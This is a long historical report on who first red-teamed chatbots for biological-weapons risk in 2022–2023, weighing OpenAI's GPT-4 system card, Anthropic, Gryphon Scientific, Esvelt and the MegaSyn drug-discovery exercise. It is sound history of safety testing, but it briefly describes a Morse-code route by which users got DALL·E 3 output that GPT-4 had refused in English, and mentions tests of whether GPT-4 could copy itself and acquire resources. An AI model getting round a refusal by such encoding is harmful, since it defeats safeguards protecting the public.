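# Who began testing language models for biological weapons risk in 2022–2023, and what the evidence can show

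## The first biological tests of chatbots and the dispute over who began them

Biological red-teaming of a chatbot is structured testing in which people try, as an attacker would, to get information from it that would help someone misuse biology, above all to make a weapon. Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had outside specialists test their models in this way in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also ran his own test, and a colleague took the results to a White House meeting. Companies still commission such work. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) opens with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release. Participants and journalists have given different accounts of who started this testing, and no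 public document settles the question.

### Language models, red teams and system cards

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in text from the internet and licensed sources. It then adjusted the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards outputs that people prefer. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public in November 2022, let people use a model of this kind through a simple chat window.

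Neither stage gives the developer a list of what the model can explain, so somebody has to question the model. Amodei (2023), the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that it was still hard to know everything a system might do wrong without releasing it widely. Casagrande (2023) explained in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that models give different answers to the same question on different attempts, and often make mistakes or fabricate. A tester therefore needs patience and enough knowledge of biology to recognise a well-written wrong answer.

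Red-teaming has a longer history in cybersecurity than in AI. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* uses an existing definition of it as a structured effort to find the weaknesses of a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by teams who take on "an attacker's mindset and methods". Developers red-teamed language models before they turned to biology. Anthropic, for instance, had already published results from red-teaming by crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks. But crowdworkers cannot tell whether a technical answer about weapons is right. Anthropic wrote in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that such subjects call for specialists with decades of experience and more than 100 hours of close work with a model. The dispute is about who first had people with biological expertise question chatbots about biological misuse.

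Test results depend on which version of a model the testers get. Developers fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, so the public version may refuse questions that an earlier version answered. OpenAI gave its experts early versions of GPT-4, and Anthropic gave its experts access without the monitoring and enforcement tools that were active on its public product.

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI issued one with GPT-4 in March 2023, inspired by earlier "model cards" and "system cards". Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on weapons of mass destruction (WMD), judged it unusually explicit. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher whom Gaulkin interviewed, could not recall another developer devoting whole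 paragraphs to what a real system had done when testers tried to make it do harmful things. However, the company decides which findings and names go into its system card.

### Why chatbots worried biosecurity specialists

Biosecurity is the work of preventing harm from dangerous organisms and toxins, whether their release is accidental or deliberate. Deliberate attacks have been rare. The New York Times counted a few dozen worldwide since 1970, most of them fairly small, including the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. It reported that most experts still think a major catastrophe is unlikely, but they worry about how many people one successful attack could kill and how many people are able to attempt one.

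The need for specialist knowledge helps keep the second number low. Amodei testified that some steps require expertise that nobody can pick up from Google or a textbook. A chatbot might lower that barrier by gathering scattered public information, explaining it in plain words and answering follow-up questions. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black recall that specialists at first distinguished between two kinds of AI model. Chatbots would "raise the floor" by making dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, available to novices. Specialised biological models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would "raise the ceiling" for experts.

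General concern about AI and bioterrorism predates the tests. According to *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, experts began to warn about it not long after COVID-19 appeared. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, raised concerns similar to Amodei's in Senate testimony on 8 March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Several people may well have thought of testing chatbots for this risk at about the same time, in which case the idea had no single originator.

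Other specialists thought the fear was overdone. OpenAI said that a weapons programme needs not only information but also materials and equipment that are often hard to get. Burden doubted in 2023 that research was the biggest obstacle, though he thought a model could shorten it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, asked The New York Times in 2026 whether an amateur could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. He worried more about experienced people with AI than about novices. The same newspaper cited research, some of it backed by AI companies, in which chatbots helped novices learn certain laboratory skills but gave little help with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus.

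Red-teaming alone cannot decide between these views, as Casagrande acknowledged. It can show that a model gives accurate answers, but researchers must compare people who have the model with people who do not to learn whether those answers help anyone more than a search engine or a library would.

Spreading true information about this subject can also be dangerous, a risk known as an information hazard. Anthropic called the details of its findings highly sensitive. Gaulkin learned nothing about the specific tests on GPT-4 from OpenAI's card or from the testers he reached. The caution is reasonable, but the confidential documents that describe the tests may also show who proposed them.

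### The parties

OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Its competitor Anthropic makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. Amodei, who trained as a biologist and co-founded Anthropic, was working at OpenAI in 2018.

Gryphon Scientific was an American consultancy for biosafety, biosecurity and emergency preparedness, in business from 2005. Its founder, Rocco Casagrande, began his public career as a United Nations weapons inspector in pre-war Iraq, where he led the UN's biological analysis laboratories, according to *Rocco Casagrande*, a profile from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health commissioned the firm to weigh the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. By 2023 Gryphon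 listed "leading LLM developers" among its clients, along with the US government and the government of a G7 country. Deloitte, the professional-services firm, bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets in late April 2024.

Esvelt, an associate professor at MIT, has warned scientists, journalists and lawmakers about synthetic biology for years. In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, a set of slides for California legislators, Esvelt (2025) gave his "personal history/bias" as CRISPR-based gene drive, a technique for spreading an engineered gene through a wild population. He has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes him less of an outsider than his White House demonstration suggests, although The New York Times, which reported the consulting, did not date it.

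### Chronology

When people disagree about credit, it matters how soon after the events a source was produced. This report calls a source contemporaneous if it was made during the events or within weeks of them, and retrospective if it was made months or years later, when the outcome was known. Two of the accounts below, the New York Times article and Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), a podcast episode with published notes, are retrospective journalism. The last column of the table gives the time between each event and its source or, where the event is itself a publication, between the publication and the testing it describes.

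| Date | Event | Source | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training; OpenAI begins to recruit outside experts | OpenAI, system card | Retrospective, by seven months |
| February 2023 | Gryphon Scientific starts work with model developers | Casagrande | Retrospective, by ten months |
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-4 system card | OpenAI; Gaulkin | Contemporaneous with the last months of testing |
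| April 2023 | White House briefing with Esvelt's test tubes | Bloomberg for the month; The New York Times for Esvelt's part | Retrospective, by sixteen months and three years |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei testifies to a Senate subcommittee | Amodei | Contemporaneous with the end of Anthropic's project |
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic publishes its post on biological red-teaming | Anthropic | Contemporaneous with the end of the project |
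| 6 December 2023 | Casagrande submits a written statement to a Senate forum | Casagrande | Contemporaneous on current work, retrospective on its start |
| 2 August 2024 | Bloomberg releases its account of the White House briefing | Bloomberg | Retrospective |
| April 2026 | The New York Times publishes its account | The New York Times | Retrospective |

### Whose idea was it?

Nobody disputes that the tests took place. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed GPT-4 testers and reported that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months, and that most of those interviewed were paid about $100 an hour for the work. Casagrande described his biologists' evaluation of Claude and other models to a Semafor reporter for *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

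The disagreement is about whose idea the tests were. Casagrande told senators that Anthropic had approached his firm. Anthropic thanked no partner by name in its own post. Bloomberg wrote that the White House visit alerted officials to the danger, and *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, on the biodefence site Pandora Report, placed Gryphon "at the forefront of AI safety". These statements do not strictly contradict one another, because "beginning" such work can mean proposing a test, paying for it, running it or making it public.

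The dates do not show that OpenAI was first either, although it began recruiting experts six months before Gryphon's work started. It was recruiting in more than a dozen fields, from law to nuclear risk, and its system card shows only that an outside biologist first questioned GPT-4 for the company sometime between August 2022 and March 2023. That could have been before or after Gryphon's first day.

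People ask who began the tests because they want to judge which individuals and institutions made a difference. If the companies thought of the tests unprompted, that counts in favour of trusting them with some of their own safety work, but if biosecurity specialists had to press them, the case for funding independent specialists is stronger. Because the answer affects trust and funding, everyone involved has a motive to claim credit for themselves or their organisation.

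## What counts as initiating, and what counts as a biological test

Who began the testing depends on what "began" and "test" mean. "Began" can refer to several acts by different people, and "test" can mean anything from asking ChatGPT one alarming question to months of work under contract. So one reader may answer "OpenAI" and another "a university laboratory" without either getting a fact wrong.

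### Five acts behind one word

Initiation covers five acts. Proposing a test means suggesting it to someone who could arrange it; a general warning that AI might help terrorists does not count. Commissioning it means deciding to go ahead with it and finding people to do it. Paying for it means covering its costs, including the salaries of staff who take part. Carrying it out means questioning the model and judging its answers. Making it public means telling outsiders that it took place or what the results were.

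In the following invented case, five parties do one act each. Larkfield, an imaginary company, is about to release a chatbot.

| Party | What the party did | When | What the party could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osei, a microbiologist | Emailed Larkfield to suggest that biologists question the chatbot | January | "It started with my email." |
| Brandt, Larkfield's head of safety | Approved the test and hired a consultancy | March | "It started when I signed the contract." |
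| A charitable foundation | Paid the consultancy | April | "It started with our grant." |
| The consultancy | Questioned the chatbot | May | "We started it, with the first question." |
| A journalist | Revealed the test in an article | September | "For the public, it started with my article." |

Suppose someone proposed a similar test to a rival company in February, and the rival published its results in June. Larkfield's test was proposed earlier, but the rival published first. A claim to have been first is therefore unclear unless it names the step, such as proposal or publication.

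In their manual *Introduction to the Study of History*, the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos explain that two statements that seem to conflict may concern different episodes of the same event. Both may then be true, but neither confirms the other. If Osei says that she proposed the test and Brandt says that she commissioned it, both can be right, but Brandt's statement is not evidence for Osei's email. The two accounts contradict each other only if Brandt says that the idea was her own and that nobody had suggested it to her. Langlois and Seignobos warn against settling such a contradiction with a compromise. In this case, no witness would support calling the idea half Osei's and half Brandt's.

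### The threshold for a biological test

In this report, a biological test is a planned series of questions meant to find out whether a language model gives information useful for misusing biology. Someone must record the answers, and someone must be able to judge whether they are right. Changing any part of this definition can change who counts as first.

In this report, biology covers living organisms, viruses and the toxins that organisms make, while nerve agents and other synthetic poisons count as chemistry. The two overlap, since the international treaties on chemical and biological weapons both cover some toxins. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, still separates them because some biological agents spread from person to person and so may do more harm than any chemical could. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 covered biological, chemical and nuclear weapons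 together under the heading of proliferation, but an expert who questioned the model only about chemicals does not count here as its first biological tester.

The system must be a language model that people can question in ordinary language. Sandbrink, a researcher at Oxford, distinguished such models from what he called biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. Despite their name, "protein language models" such as ProGen2 produce proteins using language-modelling methods, and Sandbrink classed them as design tools. He expected the distinction to blur, since a language model trained further on biological data might one day become the most powerful design tool, but it is clear enough for the systems of 2022 and 2023.

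This report does not count every question to a chatbot about biological weapons as a test. Somebody probably asked ChatGPT about anthrax on the day it became public, but left no record that a historian could date. In June 2023, Sandbrink asked ChatGPT about a point that the lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had failed to grasp. He reported that the chatbot readily explained it. He was qualified to judge the answer and he published it, but his question does not count as a test because it was a single example meant to illustrate an argument.

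A test should not need a fixed set of questions to count. Fixed questions, such as Gryphon Scientific used, make results easier to compare, but requiring them would exclude the open-ended questioning of GPT-4 by OpenAI's experts. Requiring a comparison group, whose members have the internet but no chatbot, would exclude still more. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) compared four published red-teaming studies in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. The earliest, which they call "initial work", had 9 to 12 student participants and no comparison with the internet. The RAND Corporation added that comparison in a later study with 45 participants, so a history that required a comparison group would start with RAND.

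Experts choose different starting points. Peppin and colleagues looked for studies that measure how much a model helps. Their comparison starts with the student exercise and leaves out both the expert testing of GPT-4 before its release and Anthropic's 2023 project. Sandbrink was interested in developers who check a model before releasing it, and he called OpenAI's work on GPT-4 a "prototype version" of that practice. Both choices are sound for their purposes. A low threshold suits the question of who began, because a high one would exclude the early, rough attempts in dispute.

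Another choice is whether a test must be about biology alone. OpenAI's experts covered many fields, including biology, while Anthropic's project was about biology. Both pass the threshold, but they are evidence of different things. A company that funds a project on biology alone has judged the subject worth its own budget and staff, whereas one that includes a biologist among dozens of experts may only have been filling out a list of fields. Tests by outsiders who question public chatbots without a commission from a developer belong in a separate category, since nobody at the company had to agree to them.

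Finally, a test differs from a staged demonstration. Europhysics News (2023) made a similar distinction in physics between discovery experiments, whose result nobody knows in advance, and demonstration experiments, which aim to confirm what an established theory predicts. A biologist who questions a chatbot to find out what it will say is testing it. If she then repeats the most striking exchange in front of officials, she is demonstrating a result she already has. The demonstration may have far more influence than the test, but it counts as making the result public.

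### A hard case: the drug-discovery model of 2022

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a short paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that many people would name as the first test of AI for this kind of danger. Ekins is the chief executive of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that uses software to look for new medicines, and Urbina was a senior scientist there. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company was invited in 2020 to speak about the misuse of such software at a conference on chemical and biological weapons hosted by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. While working out what to say, Ekins and Urbina decided to try misusing the software themselves.

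Their program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally marks down those that are likely to be poisonous. They made it favour poisonous ones instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The company made none of these substances, and Ekins and Urbina chose not to narrow the list further.

The exercise meets part of the definition. The researchers planned it, kept the results and knew enough chemistry to judge them. They also did not know the outcome in advance, and were surprised when the program predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX. It was therefore a test, even though they ran it for a conference presentation.

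It fails on the other points, because nerve agents are synthetic chemicals and MegaSyn is a design tool, not a language model. MegaSyn does resemble a language model in some ways. Its developers describe it in *MegaSyn* as using recurrent neural networks, an older type of network that handles a sequence piece by piece, together with SMILES, a notation that spells out a molecule as a string of characters. *Generating Focused Molecule Libraries for Drug Discovery with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Segler, Kogej and colleagues, 2017) calls networks of this type, trained on molecules, "similar to statistical language models". But MegaSyn cannot answer questions in English or explain anything, and specialists had to change how it scored molecules before it produced anything alarming. Chatbot testers were examining what a model would tell a person who lacked that expertise.

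Ekins and his coauthors did not treat language models as the danger. One of the ten recommendations in Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, mentions GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model, as an example to follow because OpenAI had at first put would-be users on a waiting list.

Writers have nevertheless classified the exercise differently. The paper used the term "biochemical weapons". Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) refers to chemical weapons in its title and "bioweapons" in its text. Ekins (2024), in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, presented the work at a chemical-security seminar of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Anyone searching old news for the first AI "bioweapons" test could easily find this one and date the testing of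 chatbots too early.

Ekins and Urbina can fairly be called forerunners of the chatbot testers, because they too turned a useful system to harmful ends, under controlled conditions, to see what it would produce. They also reached some of the same people. Ekins's slides record a White House briefing in March 2022, thirteen months before Casagrande, by Bloomberg's account, brought a box of test tubes there. Bloomberg's statement that the 2023 visit alerted officials to the danger is therefore true, at most, of chatbots and biology, since the White House had already heard about AI and chemical weapons. The slides also mention a discussion with an AI risk group at MIT in April 2022. Esvelt works at MIT, but this does not show that Ekins and Urbina's exercise inspired his.

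Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has often failed in practice, an objection that also applies to chatbots. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that the speed of such software could still shorten the process. Their disagreement is about how dangerous the results are and does not affect the date of the exercise.

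Here, much as in the Larkfield case, the five acts involved different parties. Spiez Laboratory asked for a talk, and Ekins and Urbina had the idea of running the software. The company ran it on its own computer, having developed the software with help from public research grants. Ekins says that Spiez approved the text before submission, that the editor and reviewers cut details the authors had left in, and that the journal released the paper before telling the authors.

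### Date bounds

Few of the acts in this dispute have an exact published date. For the others, historians can use the sources to set date bounds, the earliest and latest dates on which the act could have happened.

The company had no reason to attempt the MegaSyn run before the invitation, which Scientific American dates to 2020. Tech Brew covered the paper on 18 March 2022, and Ekins wrote that publication took five months, so the researchers must have finished the work by about the middle of October 2021. They had also presented it at the Spiez conference in 2021. The run therefore happened between the start of 2020 and the autumn of 2021. GPT-4 did not finish training until August 2022, so the MegaSyn run came before any test of the finished GPT-4. This would hold even if Scientific American had the year of the invitation wrong, because the order depends only on the latest date for the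 run and the earliest date for the test.

We can be sure that one event came before another only if its latest possible date is earlier than the other's earliest possible date. An outside biologist had a first session with GPT-4 at some time from August 2022 to March 2023. Gryphon started in February 2023, which falls within that range, so the sources do not show which came first.

Six of OpenAI's eight possible months fall before February, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was probably first, because there is no basis for treating each month as equally likely. OpenAI may have brought in its biologists at the start or after most of the other experts. A single dated document could settle the order. For example, an email in which the biologist mentioned a session on 5 December would move the latest possible start date from March to December, before February.

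The date of one act can limit the possible dates of another. A commission comes before the work, so whoever first engaged Gryphon must have done so by the end of February 2023, though this sets no earliest date. Proposals are the hardest act to date because an idea can circulate in conversation for months before anyone writes it down.

### Independent sources

Sources are independent if they do not draw on one another or on the same informant. Suppose that five newspapers report that Osei proposed the Larkfield test. The first reporter interviewed Osei, three others cited the first article, and the fifth telephoned Osei and heard the same story. All five articles rest on Osei's word, so they count as one source. If Brandt's calendar for January shows a meeting with Osei about "biology questions", it would be a second source, because someone other than Osei made the entry at the time and for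 another purpose.

*Introduction to the Study of History* makes the stronger claim that a hundred copies of an observation are still one observation. It adds that when only one observer could have seen a fact, every account of it must go back to that observer. Ekins's slides list sixteen media outlets, from The Economist to the BBC, as a small sample of the coverage of the MegaSyn exercise. Only people at the company ran the software, so all sixteen count as one source on what it produced that night.

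However, whether sources are independent depends on the claim. Scientific American also interviewed scientists who had no part in the work. Their opinions are separate evidence about its importance, but not about what happened on the company's computer. The manual also lists subtler ties between witnesses, including "a common interest, a common vanity, or common prejudices". A developer and its contractor may write separate accounts of a joint project, but both gain if readers believe it was the first of its kind. Their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than their agreement on, say, the month the work started.

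Close agreement can even be a reason for doubt, because two people who saw the same meeting will remember different parts of it. Accounts that give the same details in the same order probably come from one informant. The manual puts more trust in accounts that differ in most respects but agree on a few points. It advises against assuming that two sources are independent when the relation between them is unknown. It also recommends that historians attribute a claim that has only one source rather than assert it. That means writing "Casagrande says that Anthropic approached his firm", not "Anthropic approached Gryphon".

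### The grid

Answering "who began it?" requires an entry for each act and each type of test. In the Larkfield case, the entry for commissioning would be "Brandt, March", followed by the number of independent sources for it. Where there isn't enough evidence, the entry should be "unknown". The cells below stay empty until the conclusion.

| Act | Broad exercise for a developer, with biology as one topic | Developer's project on biology alone | Outsiders' test of public chatbots |
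|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | | | |
| Commissioning | | | |
| Paying | | | |
| Carrying out | | | |
| Making public | | | |

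## What the GPT-4 system card dates and what it leaves out

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 is the earliest public account of the testing in this dispute. OpenAI wrote it to describe risks and safeguards, so the dates in it are incidental. That makes them easier to believe in one respect, because nobody in March 2023 was arguing about who had first tested chatbots for biological risk, and OpenAI had no reason to move a date to win that argument. But OpenAI did want to show that it had prepared the launch carefully, and an early start to testing helped with that.

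### The dates

According to OpenAI, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the company began recruiting outside experts that month. It engaged more than 50 of them and listed 13 main fields: fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems do what people intend), industry trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biorisk, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare.

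Other passages of the card give dates for the safety work as a whole. OpenAI had been working on the model and its release plan "since early August", and spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. Early August to mid-March is a little over seven months, so either the six months began in September or the figure is rounded. The only event in the card with an exact day is the adversarial testing of the launch version, which OpenAI employees carried out on 10 March 2023. OpenAI did not mention which subjects they covered.

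August 2022 is not a firm starting date for OpenAI's own testing. In a footnote to the six-month figure, OpenAI added that some safety work had begun earlier, including tests of earlier checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Employees could therefore have questioned an unfinished GPT-4 about biology before August, though nothing in the card suggests that they did. The outside experts could not have started before August, because OpenAI had not begun recruiting them before then.

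### A text that has changed

OpenAI has altered the card since March 2023. The copy on its website contains a paragraph about an inconsistency in what GPT-4 refuses. In some cases, users could get images from DALL·E 3 by writing in Morse code a request that GPT-4 had refused in English. OpenAI thanks Shane Jones, a principal software engineer, who first identified this publicly. OpenAI had not released DALL·E 3 when the card came out, so it must have added the paragraph later. The paragraph is undated and looks no different from the older text around it. Anyone who cites the current copy as a March 2023 document therefore needs some reason to think that the sentences they cite are original.

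OpenAI attached the card to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which it first posted in March 2023 on arXiv, a preprint server that keeps dated copies of each revision. An earlier version of the report lacks the paragraph about Jones, but it contains the August 2022 dates, the 50 experts, the 13 fields, the reasons for choosing them and the section on weapons, all in the same words as the current card. Some reference numbers have changed because OpenAI added a citation elsewhere.

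Press coverage is also good evidence of how the card read in spring 2023, because reporters quoted from it. In March, Gaulkin quoted from the sentence explaining why OpenAI had approached specialists, and reported that they included experts in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In April, a Financial Times reporter quoted from the sentence that begins with the August 2022 recruitment, in *OpenAI's red team* (2023). Because both articles drew on the card, neither is an independent source for what OpenAI did.

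Those quotations don't cover the sentence about 10 March. It appears in both the earlier text of the technical report and the current card, but it is missing a word and interrupts a discussion of what red-teaming means. Someone probably inserted it late, perhaps after the first publication. The August dates have better support.

### The section on weapons

OpenAI reported the biological results in a section on weapons proliferation that covers nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons together. Testers put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and traditional search engines. They found that research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases several hours less, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to produce information that is public but hard to find, and to explain it in terms a non-expert can follow. OpenAI expected people without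 scientific training to gain the most.

The testers also found that many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that would delay an attacker, and that longer answers contained more mistakes. OpenAI added that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model to develop a weapon.

This is enough to count as a biological test, but it shows much less about how useful the model was for biology. OpenAI did not specify which of the four subjects produced the savings of several hours, how many questions the testers asked, who kept the time, or whether the same person used both tools on the same question. If one person did use both, the order matters, because someone who has just read GPT-4's answer knows what to search for. The comparison was a sensible early step, but it had no separate group working without the model, and the "several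 hours" cannot be treated as a result about biology.

It is also unclear how many of the findings concern biology. One sentence is plainly about pathogens, but others refer to "biochemical" compounds, a word as ambiguous here as in the MegaSyn paper.

The section also contains one sample question, about a bacterial toxin, and the answer only points to a public database. OpenAI labelled that answer as coming from the launch version. It says the outside experts had early versions and precursors of the launch version, so an employee probably asked this question, and probably near the end of testing, not long before the release. It is the only biological question in the section that a reader can date even roughly.

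### What OpenAI disclosed about other tests

The section on weapons is less informative about its testers than other parts of OpenAI's card, as a comparison shows.

| Subject of the test | Who did it | What OpenAI disclosed about the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, including biological ones | Unnamed testers | Nothing beyond the comparison with search engines |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Unnamed outside experts | It had contracted them |
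| Whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources | The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group | The group had several early versions, but could not fine-tune them and did not have the final one |
| Searching for and buying chemicals with added software tools | One unnamed tester with a university affiliation | The tools that the tester connected to GPT-4 |
| How the launch might speed up competition in AI | Unnamed forecasters | It chose them for their record in forecasting contests |

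The GPT-4 system card gives no dates for these tests. For biology, OpenAI also left out how many people took part, how long they spent, which versions of GPT-4 they questioned and who had asked for the subject to be covered. The 50 experts covered 13 fields, an average of about four per field, but there is no reason to think OpenAI spread them evenly.

The testers may not have included a laboratory biologist. OpenAI chose them for "prior research or experience" in the risk areas, and defined an expert as someone with relevant knowledge or lived experience. Under that definition, a policy analyst who had spent a career on the treaty against biological weapons would qualify for biorisk, as would a virologist. Earlier sections of this report referred to an outside biologist, but "an outside specialist in biological risk" would be more exact, based on the card alone.

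OpenAI had good reason to withhold the testers' questions, which could themselves be an information hazard. But the start date and the number of testers would be of no use to an attacker, and perhaps OpenAI left them out because nobody there thought readers would want them. OpenAI later reported in its *GPT-4o System Card* that more than 100 outside testers had access to that model in four phases from early March to late June 2024, and that they spoke 45 languages between them. If OpenAI published the same information about GPT-4, broken down by field, it might be easy to tell who began testing first.

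### Narrowing the date bounds

OpenAI's biological testing began sometime between August 2022 and March 2023, so it may or may not have started before Gryphon Scientific's. A start at the very beginning of that period is less likely. OpenAI began recruiting testers in August, and it is unclear how long it took to find them for each field. The testers also found the base model, the version before any fine-tuning, hard to use for finding the behaviour they were looking for, so OpenAI focused in the card on an early version fine-tuned to follow instructions. It did not date that version, but productive testing may have had to wait for it.

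OpenAI also described its method as iterative. It first guessed which areas carried the highest risk, tested those, and adjusted over several rounds of testing. The 13 fields are therefore the final list. Biorisk may have been part of the original guess in August, or OpenAI may have added it in January after a tester in another field raised it.

Other details also make it unlikely that testing began as late as the end of February. According to the technical report, OpenAI used the experts' recommendations and the data they produced in its efforts to make GPT-4 safer. In chemistry, for example, it collected additional data to improve the model's refusals of requests about making dangerous substances. It then had to train the model on such data and check the result before the launch version was ready, on or before 10 March, which would have been difficult in so little time.

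In April 2023, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired the 50 experts to test the system "last year", meaning 2022, and that the work lasted six months. The six-month figure may come from the card. The hiring date could have come from the testers the newspaper interviewed, in which case it is separate evidence.

Together, these details make it more likely that OpenAI's biological testing began in 2022 than in February or March 2023. But each describes either the experts as a group or the chemistry testing, so they date the biological work only if the biorisk specialists started at about the same time as the other experts. OpenAI worked in rounds and adjusted its list of areas, so testing in some fields must have started later than in others, and biology could have been one of them.

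### Why biology was on the list

OpenAI said its reasons for choosing the experts' fields included risks that people had already observed in language models and AI systems, and growing user interest in certain subjects. User interest more naturally explains bringing in specialists in law, education or healthcare than specialists in biological weapons, unless OpenAI had noticed people asking about such weapons, and nothing in the card suggests that it had.

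Observed risk is a better fit as an explanation for why OpenAI chose chemists and biologists to question GPT-4. The MegaSyn paper appeared five months before OpenAI began recruiting, and someone there who had read it might well have wanted such experts. But OpenAI did not mention MegaSyn when it explained its choice, so the link is only a guess.

The explanation covers commissioning, one of the five acts of initiation. OpenAI wrote that it had selected the fields, and there is no reason to doubt that. But the statement would be true whether the idea of including biology came from an employee, an outside scientist who wrote to suggest it, or an expert the company had already recruited. OpenAI also wrote that its reasons were not limited to the two it gave, so the passage is compatible even with an outside request.

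OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in its selection of testers. Most had a university education or industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought its way of finding researchers had probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

Both sides of the dispute could quote that remark. Those who think biosecurity specialists led the companies to this work can point to its mention of academic communities, since many such specialists are academics. Those who think the companies saw the danger for themselves can point out that OpenAI is an AI firm. The remark doesn't settle the dispute, because it is a general warning about bias that applies to fairness and economics as much as to biology. It does make it harder to argue that OpenAI arrived at its list in isolation, since the company itself believed that ideas current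 among researchers had probably affected what it tested. But a shared concern that reaches a company through papers, conferences and new employees is different from a specific proposal, which can be traced to an author and a date.

The GPT-4 technical report's brief description of the testing gives only four examples of the experts' fields: long-term risks from AI alignment, cybersecurity, biorisk and international security. It leaves out law, education and healthcare. The inclusion of biorisk among so few examples counts against the suspicion that OpenAI recruited a biorisk specialist merely to fill out a list. But OpenAI chose the examples when it wrote the report, after seeing the test results. They show that it took biology seriously by March 2023, though it may not have done so in August 2022.

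### Earlier OpenAI models

Before GPT-4, OpenAI had published work on systems including the language model GPT-3, the code-writing model Codex and the image generator DALL·E 2. If it had tested GPT-3 or Codex for biological misuse, its first biological test would date from before August 2022. DALL·E 2 would not count, because it cannot answer questions.

Red-teaming with outside specialists predates 2022. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI cited earlier work that used outside experts to test models in particular fields. It also acknowledged that it had used the term "red teaming" more loosely than cybersecurity specialists do, to include stress testing and boundary testing, which look for unusual cases in which a system fails. So if an older OpenAI document uses the term, that alone does not show that anyone acted as an attacker, let alone one interested in biology.

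In the system card, OpenAI compared GPT-4's tendency to invent facts with that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It cited research on GPT-3 in discussing disinformation, and on cybersecurity it judged GPT-4 not vastly better than previous generations of models. In the section on weapons, however, it compared GPT-4 only with search engines. If OpenAI had had biological results from an earlier model, that section would have been the obvious place to use them, since a comparison would have shown whether the danger was growing. Their absence suggests that there were none, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI left so much else out of the section.

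The wording of the technical report points the same way. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 shared certain risks with smaller models, such as harmful advice, faulty code and inaccurate information, but that its greater abilities created new kinds of risk. It had engaged the experts, including those in biorisk, to understand these new risks. On this account, biology was a new subject for the company's testers. That makes it hard to believe that OpenAI chose biology because of risks it had already seen in its own language models, and somewhat more plausible that a published paper or a person outside the company prompted the choice.

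## Named credits and the GPT-4 testers' own accounts

OpenAI named nobody in the system card's section on weapons, but it published the names of many people who worked on GPT-4. The card ends with thanks to outside testers, and the technical report has a long list of employees grouped by role. Several testers also spoke to reporters or on podcasts in the weeks after the launch. A search for who ran the first biological test of GPT-4 would start with these sources.

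### What thanks and credits can show

An acknowledgments section is good evidence that the people it names had some part in the work, since authors have little reason to thank people who had none. It is weak evidence on most other points, including how much each person did. Authors decide for themselves how much help deserves a mention, so one sentence can cover both a person who worked for months and a person who answered a single email.

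The people thanked may also have a say in whether they are named. Medical journals commonly advise authors to get written permission from anyone they thank, because readers may take the mention as an endorsement of the findings. Someone who refuses is left out of the record, however much they did.

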